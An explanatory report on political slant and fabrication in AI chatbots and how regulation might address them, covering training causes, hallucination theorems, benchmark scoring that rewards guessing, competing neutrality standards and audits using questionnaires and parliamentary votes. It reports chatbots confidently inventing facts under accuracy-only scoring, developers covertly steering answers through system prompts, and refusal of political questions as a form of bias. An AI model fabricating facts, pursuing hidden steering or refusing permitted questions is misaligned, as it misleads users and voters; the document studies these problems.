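# Political bias and fabrication in AI chatbots as grounds for regulation

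## What slanted and fabricated answers are, and what regulating them could mean

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out written requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are among the best known. People use them to find much of what they once looked up with a search engine or in an encyclopedia, including information about parties, elections and laws. Governments have noticed two faults in the answers. Some favour one side of a political dispute, and others state invented facts, such as a court case that never took place, as confidently as true ones.

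Political slant and fabrication have different causes, and a rule that helps with one may do nothing for the other. Politicians often conflate them. An order that President Trump signed in July 2025, for instance, restricts the US government to buying AI models that are both "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, as though one quality came with the other.

### Where a slant or a falsehood can enter

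Every chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During the initial training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions fit the training text well. The trained model reflects patterns in how people write but contains no list of checked facts. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue in a joint filing against a federal proposal on AI accuracy that, in the strictest technical sense, "accuracy" for such a program means matching the probabilities of its training text. A falsehood that thousands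 of people have repeated may fit those probabilities better than an obscure truth.

The choice of training text can also give a chatbot a political lean. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes the leftward tilt of mainstream chatbots partly to heavy use of Wikipedia and of Reddit, a discussion site whose users lean left.

After this first training, a model is not much use. It may continue a question with more questions, or ramble on without stopping. So developers put it through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers, ask people to compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. Post-training can introduce a slant through the raters' tastes or the company's guidelines for them. It can also introduce a tendency to invent, if raters reward a confident guess over an admission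 of ignorance. The three advocacy groups stress that nobody can complete this stage without making choices, so there is no purely factual original that a regulator could order a company to restore. They have a stake in that conclusion, but their description of the process is standard.

Before the user types anything, the finished chatbot receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or from another company that has rented the model. These can override the developer's defaults. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gave the example of a business that instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action (OpenAI, 2025). If a user then asks whether the chatbot believes in affirmative action, it should plainly answer no. OpenAI conceded that the user may not know that anyone has changed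 the default. A year later, the company replaced that version with one built around five core values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Many chatbots also search the web and give the model the pages they find. An answer can then be false because a page is outdated or because the model misreads an accurate one, and it can be slanted because of the choice of sources. But answers don't always lean the same way as their sources. When Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of President Trump's social network Truth Social, it used a handful of conservative outlets for every reply and still scored left of centre on two political quizzes.

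These layers change at different speeds. A first training run can take months, while a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised a fix by morning. The version he released the next day named low birth rates. Brookings thinks further training of the model most likely explains Grok's broader move to the right. Whatever the cause, an assessment of a chatbot may be out of date a day later.

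### Slant, fabrication and steering

Suppose that a town called Westmark is about to vote on a cap on rents, and that residents ask a chatbot about it.

A chatbot is politically slanted if it systematically favours one side of a political dispute in what it includes, leaves out or refuses to answer. The Westmark chatbot would be slanted if it regularly told residents about studies in which rent caps reduced building but left out studies in which the caps kept tenants in their homes, even if every study it cited was real.

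A fabrication, which many researchers call a hallucination, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact without being designed to. For example, the chatbot's statement that the Westmark council backed the cap by seven votes to two would be a fabrication if the council had never voted.

Steering is when a developer deliberately shapes a chatbot's outputs to serve its own aim. Say the company behind the chatbot owns flats in Westmark and adds a line to the system prompt telling it to dwell on the drawbacks of rent control whenever housing comes up. The answers may look just like the slanted ones above, but here the company intends the slant. Reading the answers cannot establish that intention, though a copy of the system prompt might. Steering also covers deliberate falsehoods, so if the company had ordered the chatbot to report a vote that never happened, the result should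 be called steering rather than hallucination.

An answer can be slanted, fabricated, or both. The one-sided list of real studies is accurate but slanted. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that bias can appear through framing and selective evidence even when the individual facts are correct. If a chatbot gives every resident the same wrong polling date, the answer is false but neutral, although it could damage the vote more than a slanted essay would. An invented university study showing that rent caps double homelessness is both false and slanted. Fabrications may also look like innocent mistakes individually but form a slanted pattern if they mostly affect one party's candidates. *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* proposes scoring viewpoint and truth-seeking separately, since a single score would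 hide which of them had gone wrong.

The distinction matters in practice because the two faults need different proof. Checking one answer against a reliable record is enough to establish a fabrication, but one answer rarely establishes a slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines political bias as inconsistency, so a person who dislikes all animals equally has no bias against cats, however harsh their remarks about cats. The paper also shows how small a change can tilt a text. Reporting that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims leaves a different impression from reporting that it contained controversial claims but was well received, though the facts are the same. Any single choice of that kind is defensible, so only a comparison across many answers, ideally to matched requests from opposite sides, reveals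 a tendency. Even-handedness usually means giving such matched requests equal help, depth and quality. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide which requests match, for example that Obama and Reagan, one of the pairs in the paper's test, are fair counterparts.

It is harder to say what an unslanted answer would look like. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that true neutrality is impossible, since a moderate opinion is itself a political position, and that developers can only approximate it. There are several ways to approximate it, and they conflict with one another.

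One standard for judging slant is proportion. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to grade the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia against Wikipedia. It took its standard from Wikipedia's own policy, which is to present significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, keep facts apart from opinions, and not exaggerate fringe views. To check that this did not simply favour Wikipedia, the researchers deleted the definition from the grading instructions and graded 100 pairs of articles again. The verdicts almost always went the same way as before, which suggests that the wording did not skew them, though the models doing the grading could still be biased.

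Another standard is approval. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choosing the answer with the highest approval from whichever side approves of it least. Suppose 90% of supporters and 40% of opponents of the Westmark cap approve of one answer, and 60% of each group approve of a second. The second would be chosen, despite its lower average, because its lowest approval is 60% and the first answer's is 40%.

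If one camp in a dispute denies a well-established fact, a standard based on proportion would give that camp a sentence in the answer, while one based on approval would give its members a say over the whole answer. The 2025 Model Spec tried to sort questions by type. The chatbot was to answer factual questions from the evidence and generally take no stance on moral ones, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. But many political questions are both factual and moral, and testers who start from different standards can reach opposite verdicts on the same text.

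Abstention (an answer that admits ignorance) is a remedy for fabrication, but whether declining to answer remedies slant is disputed. Stanford researchers cited by Brookings list refusing political questions among the ways to approximate neutrality. OpenAI counts refusing without good reason as one of five forms of political bias, and in its 2025 Model Spec it described refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as itself an agenda. A regulator that rewarded refusals would satisfy those who consider them neutral but would fault products designed to avoid them.

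### The kinds of rule

Governments have a range of tools, and they differ mainly in whom they bind and when.

The mildest regulations are conditions on government purchases, such as the "truth-seeking" order of July 2025. It binds companies only as sellers to federal agencies, and it lets them comply by disclosing ideological judgments through the system prompt. A company that wants a federal contract may still well prefer to sell the same model to everybody.

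Deception law also reaches private customers. It punishes businesses that mislead people about what they are buying, and American officials have already used it against a company that overstated how well its software detects AI-written text and another that sold its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as deception. This theory fits steering far better than fabrication. The law firm Steptoe's note *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal targets deliberate design choices and does not treat hallucinations alone as violations.

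Mandatory disclosure would require companies to publish facts about their products. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who oppose the FTC's plan, see promise in publishing system prompts and model cards (short standard summaries of a model). They cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants favoured some openness about system prompts. Publishing these prompts would reveal the slant in the Westmark landlord example, but not a slant introduced in post-training, because that wouldn't appear in the prompt.

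Platform-level regulation places duties on a company for as long as it runs a chatbot. The law might require the company to assess risks periodically, admit outside auditors, or correct errors that people report. These duties can continue to apply as the product changes, but they require a regulator with staff and access, and some agreement on what auditors should look for.

A pre-release check is a test or approval that a model must pass before the public may use it, roughly as with a new medicine. Brookings urges thorough testing of political safeguards before deployment, which a company could do voluntarily. A legal requirement is a bigger step, and Grok's overnight change of answer shows the difficulty. Requiring approval for every new system prompt would stall updates, but if prompts are exempt, the product in use a week later may no longer be the one that was checked.

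Finally, regulation could take the form of liability after harm, where an injured person sues and a court decides who pays. This suits a fabrication with an identifiable victim, such as a man whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted thief. It works poorly for slant, because a thousand mildly one-sided answers about rent may shift a town's opinion without causing any one resident a loss to sue over.

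### What the evidence has to show

Anyone who argues that a fault in chatbots justifies regulation has to show five things: that the fault is common enough to matter, that it does harm, that someone can measure it reliably, that the company under the rule can fix it, and that the rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The case for regulating slant has to meet all five on its own evidence, and so does the case for regulating fabrication.

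How common a fault appears depends on which responses are counted. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. But that total includes recipes, computer code and holiday plans, and the company attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers could be far higher. Even at the published rate, a billion responses could include up to 100,000 biased ones. Severity also matters, since one invented criminal record may be worse than many lopsided summaries.

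The harm from fabrication is fairly easy to describe. For example, a voter who trusts the wrong polling date stays home on the right one. The harm from slant is contested. Newspapers take sides every day, and the law in free countries mostly lets them. The argument for treating chatbots differently depends on a claim by Phan and colleagues that people often take the answers as neutral and authoritative, and so do not discount them as they would an editorial. Testing whether slanted answers change minds requires experiments on people, because studying the answers alone cannot show this.

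Reliable measurement means that two competent testers, working separately on the product people actually use, would reach the same result. A company can hardly comply with a standard if the result depends on who runs the test. Brookings knew of no shared industry benchmark for political bias, and complained that outsiders cannot properly check the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic built for themselves. The three advocacy groups favor disclosure in principle but judge today's benchmarks in general too flawed for the law to require them.

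A rule should require only changes that the company it binds can make. A business that rents a model can rewrite its own system prompt but usually cannot redo the original developer's training. Developers can do more. Phan and colleagues, for example, used roughly a thousand training prompts to make a small open model markedly more consistent. They also found that rewarding balance alone pushed the model towards hedging and refusal, so a badly drafted rule could make answers balanced but useless. Companies can also lower the rate of invented facts, but a rule that allowed none would force them to withhold many correct answers along with the false ones.

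The drawbacks of regulation include auditing expenses, delays, and the loss of good answers that people would otherwise get. Regulation also risks giving whoever holds office a say over what counts as neutral. A legislator can weigh these drawbacks only against the harm a rule would prevent, which is smaller than the existing harm because no rule works every time. The balance differs for each type of rule. Publishing an existing system prompt takes little effort, so fairly modest evidence could support requiring it. Requiring official approval for every new version of a chatbot before its release would need much more evidence.

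## Theory: why models fabricate and why they lean

Whether a company can fix a fault depends on what causes it. Researchers have a fairly exact explanation of fabrication, supported by theorems. The explanation of political slant is much less exact, and rests on a few experiments and an unsettled argument about whether an unslanted answer exists.

### Why the first training produces invented facts

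In May 2025 researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such answers by comparing writing a text that contains no falsehood with judging whether a finished text is valid. It proves that any model that can write text can also be used to judge it, so where judging is hard, the model must also make errors when writing. The proof concerns base models, which have had their initial training on text but no post-training.

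Take all the plausible statements about people's birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years. Now set the judge a test in which half the items are real training text, which the proof assumes to be entirely correct, and half are errors picked at random. To turn the model into a judge, look up the probability it assigns to each item, and accept the item as valid if that probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The judge will misclassify some share of the items, and the theorem ties that share to the model's own writing:

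error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

If the judge accepts an error, the model gave a false text a fairly high probability and will therefore write it fairly often. If the judge rejects a valid text, the model gave that text too little probability and spread its probability thinly over many texts. Most of that probability falls on errors, because errors far outnumber valid texts. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of text makes up only half of the test. So if the judge mislabels 10% of the items, the model will err about 20% of the time when it writes, less the two corrections.

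Both corrections are usually small. One is the ratio of valid texts to errors, which is tiny for birthdays. The other, δ, measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. For the model, δ is the gap between the total probability it gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that falls among them. The first training pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

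Chatbots rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that its training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to approximate the chance that the next one will be new. For example, if a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 20%.

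This implies that a base model's fabrication rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound in this example is slightly lower, about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, and the gap shrinks as the training data grow. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure whose error rate barely exceeds the share of facts that appear only once, so the estimate is close to exact in this setting.

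The Westmark council's vote on rents is the kind of fact models may get wrong if the only record is one set of minutes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) name town meeting notes as a likely source of one-off facts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work. Capital cities appear so often that the bound predicts no errors for them, and models rarely get them wrong. The 2026 paper reports that a separate empirical study largely confirmed the relationship.

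The result on one-off facts rests on strong assumptions that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be phrased in only one way, and that users' questions arrive in the same mix as in the training text. Real training text contains errors, and people can phrase most facts in several ways, both of which should raise the actual error rate. But few political facts are as arbitrary as a birthday. A model could partly guess a council's vote from its party make-up, which should lower the rate. The theory also treats a biography with one wrong date and a wholly invented biography as equal errors.

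The one-off explanation does not fit a well-known kind of fabrication, the invented academic reference, because most published works appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. A poor fit between model and task also explains why DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably counts one. Different errors therefore need different repairs. A better-designed model can count letters, and a search tool can fetch the council minutes, but more training on the same text will not supply a fact that the text lacks.

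### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training should teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare models, score answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, might score it below a passable answer containing invented details. A company that picks the version with the highest scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

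The remedy proposed in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is to give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points on average, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t.

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.) Abstaining always earns 0, and answering earns the following on average:

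| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even guessing someone's birthday at random has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

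The 2026 paper tested whether such scoring discourages a known remedy, which is to ask a model the same question twice and have it abstain if its answers disagree. The researchers tried this on four leading models with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. It cut errors in all four, but it also cut accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4. A company judged on accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy raised scores at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including zero. The models were also overconfident. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

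This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize caution, but weaker evidence that public rankings are why companies release models that guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the blame on tests that other organizations maintain. A developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training, whatever the rankings reward. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so in practice the company has to choose the threshold. It could reasonably set a higher one for polling dates than for film trivia.

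### Is fabrication inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that no developer can ever eliminate fabrication. If that were true in the sense that matters for legislation, a law requiring zero fabrication would be pointless, and companies could argue that every false answer was unavoidable.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof, which uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization technique. The proof sets up a table with a row for every possible model and a column for every possible question. It then defines the correct answers so that they contradict the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. A refinement makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so that every model is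 wrong infinitely often. More data, a larger model or a better prompt cannot change this result, because the proof covers every possible model.

The proof shows that for any set of models there is some possible set of facts about which they will all fabricate, but not that the facts people ask about are like that. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but argue that it doesn't matter in practice. Even if a model fabricates on infinitely many questions, those questions may rarely come up. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, but hardly anyone asks them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a fabrication can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Getting enough data is hard for one-off facts,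 because so little is written about them, but this is a practical limit that developers can work on.

The possibility of abstaining further weakens the proofs that hallucination is inevitable. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question, so their formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. In their discussion they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once it answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth makes that answer wrong. They also concede that their main theorem does not apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge such as a database, as many of today's chatbots do. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility theorem. It also interprets an earlier argument,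 that a model cannot reliably detect its own hallucinations, as a claim that checking every fact in real time is impractical.

The lower bound on fabrication in Kalai's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), holds for calibrated models, meaning those whose probabilities match their training text, but post-training can break that match. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, but few people would pay for it. A developer can therefore reach almost any rate of fabrication by having the model refuse more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. Fewer correct answers are lost as the model gets better at distinguishing them from its incorrect ones.

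### Where a political lean might come from

No comparable theorem exists for slant. Researchers have proposed four main sources, some better supported than others: the training text, the preferences of the people who rate answers, the developer's written guidelines, and the system prompt.

Training text is the most familiar explanation for political bias in chatbots, and it surely affects their lean, but it doesn't seem to account for the leftward lean of finished products on its own. *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023) attributed political bias to training text, and Brookings points to Wikipedia and Reddit in particular. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites other research that traced political bias back to opinions in the training text. But if the text alone made chatbots lean left, base models should lean left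 as well. The same paper cites 2023 work by Santurkar and colleagues, which found instead that base models leaned further right and moved left after further training.

That result suggests the lean may come from the raters. During post-training, developers often score the chatbot's drafts with a reward model, a second program that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they would prefer. If the reward model favours one side, the chatbot will drift towards it. Fulay and colleagues tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models.

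This fits the idea that raters' tastes push chatbots left, but it does not separate the effect of those tastes from other causes. Each reward model began as a base model, so some of the preference may predate the ratings. The three models also differed in training data and method as well as size. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the statement pairs, and if it phrased left-wing positions a little more persuasively, the scores would partly reflect that phrasing.

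The evidence on written guidelines is indirect. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, asked several models for opinions on statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its replies and avoided the question in another 17%, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. The researchers think Anthropic's written principles for Claude probably explain its caution. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because the two models differ in so many other ways. A proper test would train the same model twice under different guidelines.

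A system prompt is easier to test because a developer can change it without changing anything else. A prompt telling a chatbot to argue one side can make it do so, as changes to Grok's instructions have publicly shown. It is less clear how much of the ordinary, unintended lean comes from prompts. Prompts also don't reliably correct bias. Fisher and colleagues observe that telling a model to avoid subjective political questions often fails when the bias is implicit or the language is coded.

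How a developer corrects a lean depends on its source. The developer can change the prompt without retraining the model, but recruiting more varied raters or revising guidelines means repeating part of post-training. Changing the mix of training text may mean training the model again from the start.

### When training for truth moves the politics

Developers could try to avoid raters' politics by rewarding truth instead of approval. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims about people and things checked against Wikipedia, questions designed to catch common misconceptions, and 4,000 very simple truths and falsehoods written by language models. They used three sizes of base model with each dataset. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the reward models scored left-leaning political statements higher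 than right-leaning ones, and the larger models usually leaned further.

The researchers had not expected this, and checked two explanations. The first was that some of the supposedly neutral facts were political. They found political content in about 2% of the misconception questions and in less than 1% of the other collections, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed this content before training, but the lean still appeared. The second explanation was style. If false statements and right-wing statements both used the word "not" more often, a reward model might penalize the word and appear to penalize the politics. They therefore trained a very simple model that used only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the 4,000 machine-written facts, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three collections, its scores bore no clear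 relation to those of the full models.

The breakdown by topic doesn't fit very well with the simpler explanation that left-wing statements are more often true. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values, and climate change stood out much less. On the death penalty and taxation, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Fulay and colleagues suggest that base models may already have absorbed how politicized some topics are, and that truth training somehow draws on this, but they leave the cause open. The reward models may also have learned quirks of the four collections rather than anything general about truth.

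The study covers only small, open reward models and American politics, so it does not show how far the politics of a chatbot on sale today would shift. It is still relevant to rules such as the US purchasing order of July 2025, which requires both truth-seeking and neutrality. A developer that trains a model to be more factually accurate cannot assume that its political lean will stay the same, and should measure it again afterwards.

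### Whether there is a neutral answer to aim for

Saying that a model leans politically assumes a neutral position, and some researchers deny that one exists. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) begins with the fact that these models approximate the patterns of human writing. Resnik compares three statements about American nurses: that they work in healthcare, that they probably wear blue at work, and that they probably wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition. The other two happen to be true at present, and it would be wrong to rely on the last when guessing who at a party is a nurse. A model's initial training treats all three as patterns in text, with nothing to mark which would be wrong to use.

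Resnik adds that any useful system has predispositions, and that deciding which ones are harmful is a moral question. Post-training may also fix only the bias that is easy to see. Resnik cites research in which models said flattering things about African Americans when asked directly, yet showed prejudice against text written in African Americans' dialect. Similarly, a chatbot might write a balanced essay on rent caps and still pick one-sided sources when it summarizes the housing news. Resnik's paper is about social stereotypes, though, and is an argument meant to provoke debate. It gives a reason to expect some bias in every model but does not predict which party will benefit, or by how much.

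Fisher and colleagues apply a similar argument to politics. A moderate view is still a view, as the Stanford work described earlier points out, and they add that staying silent is not neutral either, because declining to act tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality, because that would require either predicting uncertain effects or knowing the developer's intentions. And since chatbots choose words partly by chance, one that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

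They do not conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining the question | Withholds useful information, and is itself slanted if one side's questions meet it more often |
| Avoidance | Offering related facts without a direct answer | Can frustrate users or seem to endorse the status quo |
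| Reasonable pluralism | Setting out all reasonable views | Long answers, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a one-sided answer as such | A labelled answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Leaves no room for personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own lean | May entrench it |
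| System transparency | Publishing the chatbot's known leanings and their sources | Leaves the leanings in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many chatbots with different leanings | Users must know which is which |

Some of these standards contradict each other. A chatbot that gives every resident of Westmark the same answer about rents satisfies uniform neutrality but fails reflective neutrality, while one that flatters tenants and landlords in turn does the opposite. But models can also differ a good deal on a single standard. When Fisher and colleagues asked four models thousands of political opinion questions, GPT-4o set out several viewpoints 99% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 took a side without acknowledging it in about 21% of its replies, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. GPT-4o also labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of human checkers in only 75% of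 a small sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, labelling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o's 99% and the other models' results.

Companies therefore cannot excuse political bias on the grounds that perfect neutrality is impossible, any more than they can excuse fabrication on the grounds that perfect accuracy is impossible. Engineering cannot settle which of the conflicting standards of neutrality to use, but once a company or a legislature has chosen one, developers can train a chatbot towards it and outsiders can measure how far the chatbot departs from it.

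## Controlled tests I: political questionnaires and votes

Outside researchers have mostly measured the politics of chatbots with questionnaires written for people. The tester shows the model one statement at a time and tells it to pick from a short list of answers, such as "agree" and "disagree". Because a model's word choices are partly random, careful testers present each statement several times, each in a new conversation, and average the answers or take the most common one.

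Some questionnaires turn the answers into a position on a scale. The Political Compass, a website with 62 statements, gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. Others compare the answers with those of political parties. Suppose Westmark has two parties and a voting aid with five statements:

| Statement | Tenants' List | Owners' Union | Chatbot |
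|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rents | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Sell the town car park to a developer | Disagree | Agree | Neutral |
| Cut the business tax | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Pay for more police patrols | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Make buses free for pupils | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

The chatbot gives the same answer as the Tenants' List on three of the five statements, scoring 60%, and the same answer as the Owners' Union on one, scoring 20%. Its remaining answer, "neutral", matches neither party's. If the tester removed that option, the scores would become either 80% and 20% or 60% and 40%, depending on the chatbot's new answer. The choice of statements matters just as much. If the tester replaced the statement about buses with a second one about policing, on which the chatbot again matches the Owners' Union, the parties would tie at 40%.

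### Twenty-six models on three questionnaires

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models released in 2023 and 2024 on American opinion-survey questions and found that most leaned left or centre-left. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in 26 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model took the Political Compass ten times, along with two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues (46 statements) and 8Values (70 statements).

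On the Political Compass, whose scales run from −10 to 10, all 26 models scored left of zero on economics, and 25 scored on the libertarian side of the social scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest from the centre, at −6.5 on economics and −7.8 on the social scale. Grok 4 was close to the economic centre, at −0.4. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of a few models tested separately, was the only model on the economic right, at +3.0. The scores were fairly stable across runs. Differences between models accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation on each scale, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the rest.

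The three questionnaires gave similar results on economics, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between their economic scales (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their results differed on liberty and authority. The Political Compass social scale had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority scale (0.03). It correlated more strongly with the SapplyValues scale for cultural progressivism, at 0.64 in one of the paper's analyses and 0.72 in another. GPT-4.1, for example, scored −5.4 on the Political Compass social scale, well into the libertarian half, but +2.1 on the SapplyValues authority scale, on the authoritarian side. Of the 26 models, 21 fell on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues, most of them only slightly. So the common description of chatbots as "libertarian left" depends on which questionnaire the tester used. The Political Compass has many questions about abortion,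 child-rearing, religion and sex, so its social scale may measure cultural attitudes more than views about state power.

The audit also adds evidence on where the lean comes from. Sakhawat and colleagues compared two base versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the same models after post-training. The larger one moved left from −0.5 to −4.2 on the Political Compass economic scale, and the smaller one only from −0.6 to −1.0. This fits the earlier finding that models move left after their initial training, but two pairs of models from one company are weak evidence.

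Next, the researchers tested whether a model's questionnaire scores predicted how it would rate the slant of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of the reference labels. They labeled far-left articles correctly 19% of the time and far-right articles only 2% of the time, but the far-left figure is based on just 78 ratings, from 26 models rating three articles each. The reference labels also described news outlets, so a weather report from a far-right site counted as a far-right article. The questionnaire scores did not significantly predict any of the errors. With only 26 models, the analysis could have missed a modest link, but it doesn't support using a chatbot's score on a political questionnaire to infer how it will handle the news.

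### Votes in real parliaments

Political quizzes contain few statements, and these may be badly chosen. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead tested models on real motions: 2,701 from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They cut each motion down to the action it proposed, because the preamble often argues for it, and told the models to reply only "for" or "against". For Spain they also allowed abstention. They then compared the replies with how the parties had voted. Most of the models were small, and none was newer than 2024. The best known were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

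In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties. They agreed least with parties on the right, namely the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. Some of this may be due to a tendency to say yes, since a model that approves most proposals will agree more often with parties that do the same.

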